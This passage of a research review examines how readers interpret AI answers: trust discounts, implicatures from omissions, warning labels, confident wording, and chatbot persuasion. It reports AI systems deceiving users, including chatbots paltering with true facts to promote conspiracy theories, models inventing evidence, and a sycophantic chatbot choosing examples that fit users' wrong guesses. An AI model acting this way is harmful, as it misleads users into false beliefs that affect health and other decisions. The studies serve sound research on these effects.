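odds of truth after reading = odds before reading × P(speaker says it | true) / P(speaker says it | false)

Suppose a reader thinks that a person is 20 times as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false, while an AI is only 10 times as likely. If the statement already seemed 90% likely, the reader should be 99.4% confident after hearing it from the person and 98.9% from the AI. If it seemed only 10% likely, the figures are 69% and 53%. The same distrust therefore lowers confidence much more for an unlikely statement than for a plausible one. For a statement that seemed 50% likely, as the one about the giraffe might, the difference is about four percentage points, which would be hard to detect with 29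 participants.

People may also use a source they distrust because it is convenient. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often. They could ask it questions at any hour without embarrassment. One knew AI makes mistakes but admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". That student also mentioned checking its answers, so using an AI doesn't necessarily mean believing it. Eight interviews can't show how common it is for people to turn more often to a source they trust less.

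Readers who discount a statement because it came from an AI may later forget its source. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 people 84 trivia statements on pages from six websites, three written by AI and three by humans. In a surprise memory test, participants recognised most of the statements. But when they had forgotten which website a statement came from, their estimated chance of still remembering the type of author was 0% for AI and 12% for humans. They also rarely remembered the exact website, so they may have paid little attention to sources of any kind.

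## Whether users are misled by what AI text suggests without saying

Even someone who checks every sentence of a chatbot's answer can come away with a false belief. Suppose a person starting a new medicine asks a chatbot, "Does this medicine interact with alcohol?" and it replies, "Yes, it can make you slightly drowsy." That is true, but the combination can also cause dangerous internal bleeding. The question was obviously about safety, so a cooperative and well-informed source would have mentioned the bleeding first. A reader who assumes the chatbot is such a source will conclude that drowsiness is the worst that can happen.

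### What a direct test needs

An experiment could test whether people draw this conclusion, and whether it matters who gives the answer. It would need four things:

1. A message that is literally true but has a false implicature. The answer about drowsiness would do, with an invented medicine so that participants don't already know its effects.
2. A control version that cancels the implicature, such as the same answer followed by "I looked up drowsiness only."
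3. A measure of what readers end up believing, such as how likely they think a serious reaction is. Asking whether they trust the chatbot would not show this.
4. A source label, so that some participants think a chatbot wrote the answer and others think a pharmacist did.

The control version is needed because the answer's calm tone or fluent wording might reassure people without any implicature. Both versions share these features, so any difference in their effects should come from the implicature. The control needs careful wording, because "There may be other effects" would hint that there are some and could alarm readers instead of returning them to their initial beliefs.

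The control is also needed to measure a machine discount. Suppose readers of the original answer put the chance of a serious reaction at 5% when a pharmacist gives the answer and 11% when a chatbot does, while readers of the control version put it at 20% and 26%. The implicature has lowered the estimate by 15 points in both cases, so there is no discount. Without the control, the chatbot readers' higher initial worry could be mistaken for one.

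No experiment with all four features has turned up so far. The nearest studies have one or two of them.

### What explanations of a prediction leave out

Some of the clearest evidence about omission comes from explanations of a computer program's predictions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a program that predicted the risk of chronic disease. All the explanations were accurate. For each, participants judged one statement that the explanation gave enough information to assess and one that it did not, choosing between "true", "false" and "cannot infer".

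One explanation was a chart showing how a person's predicted risk would change with two health measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, if the others stayed the same. Participants correctly judged statements about what the chart showed 85% of the time. They did much worse with the statement that these two measurements were the most influential of all seven, which they couldn't tell from the chart. They recognised this kind of gap most often, 39% of the time, with a different explanation that told people what change would have altered their prediction. The rate for the chart was significantly lower.

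Participants who thought the chart showed the two most influential measurements may have drawn an implicature, because someone designing a helpful chart would presumably have chosen the measurements that mattered most. The software had picked two at random from those with any influence. If so, they made the same assumption as the Heidelberg students who thought that a psychologist had chosen the details about Hans K. for a reason, except that nobody told the chart's readers about the random draw.

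The results may have simpler explanations. Many people know that glucose matters in diabetes, one of the diseases in the study, and could have answered from that knowledge. Xuan and colleagues also counted "false" as a misinterpretation, though someone who chose it had not inferred that the two measurements mattered most. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time, so even 39% is not far above chance. Participants may also have applied the cooperative principle to the *questionnaire*, assuming that the researchers would not ask about something the explanation left open.

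People who inferred more than the explanation supported were often confident, and for two of the four kinds of explanation they were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews similar findings, including studies in which people took an explanation of one prediction as a description of the whole system. To find out how much of this overreading is implicature, researchers could tell half of the participants that the software had picked the two measurements at random. If people overread because they assume the measurements were chosen deliberately, far fewer in that half should call them the most influential.

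### What a missing label suggests

When some news headlines carry warnings, people may also draw conclusions about those that don't. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. In the second, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines. The warning was a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false ones. The table compares responses to headlines without a warning between people who saw warnings on other headlines and people who saw none.

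| Measure | Headlines | No warnings on any headline | Warnings on other headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating, 0 to 1 | False | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| Accuracy rating, 0 to 1 | True | 0.530 | 0.542 |
| Would consider sharing | False | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| Would consider sharing | True | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The effect on accuracy ratings was tiny, though statistically reliable. In the first experiment, 21.5% of the participants who were asked thought that a headline without a tag had been checked and verified. They inferred this from the missing tag, just as a user might take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well.

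This inference can be reasonable and still mislead. In the second experiment, each participant saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. In the group with warnings, 12 of the false headlines had a stamp, which left 20 without one, 16 of them true. A headline without a stamp was therefore 80% likely to be true, compared with 50% in the group without warnings. Participants were right, on average, to give unstamped headlines more credit, but they also gave it to the four that were false.

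A third group in the second experiment comes close to the control that a direct test needs. For this group, Pennycook and colleagues also stamped 12 of the true headlines "TRUE", which left four true and four false headlines unstamped. A missing stamp now meant only that nobody had checked the headline, and the extra willingness to share disappeared. This supports the idea that people had been reasoning about what the fact-checkers would have done. But participants were slightly less willing to share the unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all, which the reasoning does not predict. A headline may simply look better beside ones marked "FALSE" and worse beside ones marked "TRUE".

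Researchers have since looked for the same effect with labels on AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Germans 12 Instagram-style posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. When three of the six AI images carried a label, people became slightly more confident that the events in the other images had really happened, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.031). The labels lowered confidence in the images that carried them by about 0.09.

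Most of the evidence that labelling some images makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic comes from authentic images, where the increase misled nobody. For unlabelled AI images, the increase was only 0.011 and not statistically significant. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found that labelling some content made the rest seem more authentic, while *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this for political images.

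These experiments examined what people infer from a labelling system. They show that omissions can mislead, but because none of them varied whether a person or an AI had applied the labels, they don't show whether an AI's omissions mislead less than a person's.

### Long answers and confident answers

The answer about drowsiness might also mislead users because of its confident wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. Participants read the model's explanation but could not see the probability the model assigned to its answer.

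The first experiment used the explanations that the models gave by default. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's own probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had chosen questions that covered the full range of the models' confidence, so two of the models got only 55% and 50% right. Someone who expected ordinary questions would have had reason to guess higher.

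In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones, and 9 for those that gave only the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure described above was 54% for the long explanations and 57% for the shortest.

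An implicature could produce this result. Under Grice's maxim of Quality, speakers should not say what they lack evidence for, so a reader might assume that a source with a lot to say has a lot of evidence. But people may find a long text more impressive, or be convinced by one argument in it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It would help to tell readers that a researcher had set the length of each answer, because a long answer would then no longer suggest that the model had more evidence, but it would still look impressive.

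The explanations also differed in how certain they sounded. Participants were most confident when the model wrote "I am sure", less so when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and least when it wrote "I am not sure". This does not show that participants drew a scalar implicature from "somewhat sure" to "not completely sure", because someone who took "somewhat sure" literally, as *at least* somewhat sure, would also be less confident than after reading "sure". "Not sure" states the doubt outright and requires no inference.

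Steyvers and colleagues had told the models which phrase to use, regardless of the probability the model assigned to its answer. Relying on the phrase therefore misled readers, as it would the file owner whose backup program prints "some" every time. When the researchers looked only at answers where the phrase happened to match the model's own probability, people who read the phrases the same way gave estimates closer to the models' real accuracy and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

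Even so, a confident wrong answer misleads mainly through its literal content. A false implicature requires a correct answer that leaves a false impression.

### True statements in support of a false conclusion

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

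In an experiment with 814 people who talked to the standard version of GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points among those whose chatbot argued for it. About 23% of the chatbot's supporting claims were false. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 818 people and told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims fell to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.55 points (95% interval 2.51 to 6.58).

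That average understates how persuasive the accurate arguments were. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or between seven and eight points.

Costello and colleagues describe this as *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. The chatbot could emphasise suspicious facts, leave out their context, or put two facts side by side so that they seemed connected. A fact-checker checking each claim separately might find no errors.

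The remaining false claims may have contributed to the rise in belief. Conversations contained an average of 12 claims that the researchers could check, and 5.9% of these were false, or about 0.7 per conversation. But belief also rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, so false claims are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

It is less clear that implicature explains the rest. The chatbot was openly arguing for the theory, so participants didn't have to infer its point. The number of facts may have persuaded them, or they may have accepted the conclusion because the chatbot seemed to. The experiment measured belief directly, but it had no version that cancelled the false suggestion and no group that thought a person was writing. A useful control would present the same facts with the missing context restored.

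In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were allowed to invent evidence, and they raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. Claude raised belief the most, though it made the fewest false claims of the three (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini). The models differed in many other ways, but persuasion evidently did not depend simply on how much they made up. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief in them by 14 points.

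*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. In the experiment that included both kinds of adviser, participants trusted the AI 83% of the time and the human 65%.

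This is the reverse of a machine discount, but the advisers wrote their own messages, so the AI's advantage may have come from better arguments. The study also can't isolate the effect of true but misleading statements, because an adviser who argued for a wrong answer was already saying something false.

### Misleading without meaning to

Costello and colleagues instructed their chatbot to persuade people, but a chatbot can mislead without such instructions. It might mention only drowsiness because the web page it found mentioned nothing else, or because its developers trained it to be brief. Such an answer may not implicate anything in Grice's strict sense, but readers can still form a false belief, because that depends on what they presume.

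Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how a chatbot can mislead people with examples that are all correct. They gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. They made three guesses in all. The experiment varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

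| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no instructions about which examples to choose had much the same effect as one told to choose examples that fitted the user's guess. People became more confident, but very few found the rule.

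A calculation shows why a careful reader can be misled in this way. Suppose you think the rule is either "three different even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two", and consider them equally likely. Using numbers up to 20, 720 sequences fit the first rule and only eight fit the second. If the chatbot draws a sequence at random from those that fit the real rule, 8-10-12 is 90 times as likely under the second rule (1/8 compared with 1/720). After seeing it, you should be 99% sure that the numbers have to go up by two.

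But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 *because* you had guessed that the numbers go up by two, it would have given you that sequence under either rule. The example is then not evidence for one rule over the other, and you should still be at 50%. The error comes entirely from misunderstanding how the chatbot chose its example.

Batista and Griffiths assume that people treat the examples as a fair sample, which doesn't require them to think about the chatbot's aims. Someone who presumed cooperation would make the same mistake for a different reason. A helpful teacher would answer a wrong guess with an example that contradicts it, so they would take an example that fits their guess as a sign that it is right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because no group knew how the chatbot chose its examples and no group believed a person was choosing them.

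The confidence figures also need some caution, because about 16% of the people who saw random sequences did not give a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. Those who left might have answered differently, but they could hardly account for a gap of more than 60 points.

### Why a machine discount gives only partial protection

A reader who draws weaker inferences from a machine's words should be harder to mislead in this way. How much harder depends on how far the reader still expects the machine to mention what matters. Suppose the person asking about alcohol starts with a 20% suspicion that the medicine has a serious interaction. The calculation is like the one for the pharmacy that a voice assistant didn't name, with *c* now the probability, in that person's opinion, that the source would have mentioned a serious interaction if there were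 one. If the source would have mentioned the drowsiness in any case, the result is:

P(serious interaction | only drowsiness mentioned) = 0.2(1 − *c*) / (1 − 0.2*c*)

| Chance that the source would have mentioned it (*c*) | Reader's estimate of a serious interaction |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 0% | 20% |

Suppose someone expects a pharmacist to mention a serious interaction 95% of the time and a chatbot to do so 80% of the time. If neither mentions one, the person might put the risk at 1% after talking to the pharmacist and 5% after talking to the chatbot. The second estimate is less wrong, but someone who will drink whenever the risk seems to be below 10% will drink in either case. In the ChatGPT game, too, people still drew the inference from the chatbot's messages, though less strongly than from an adult's.

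A reader who draws no conclusion from what the chatbot leaves out would only return to 20%. They would avoid false reassurance but still wouldn't learn about the bleeding. If the answer is complete and drowsiness really is the only effect, they would go on worrying about a danger that doesn't exist.

Distrusting what an AI says does not necessarily protect people from what it suggests. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people in the UK considered an article less accurate when it carried an AI label. But a reader can doubt a chatbot's statement that a medicine causes drowsiness and still assume that drowsiness is the worst it could cause. Doubting that the chatbot is cooperative would also do little to protect people who are swayed by the length of its answers or who assume its examples are representative.

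People could learn to make a larger allowance if they found out when an answer had misled them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation accepted a consistently accurate AI's advice 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong AI persuaded participants 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. People often get no feedback about omissions, or get misleading feedback. For example, someone who reads about the drowsiness, has a drink and feels only a little sleepy has had an experience that seems to confirm the chatbot's answer.
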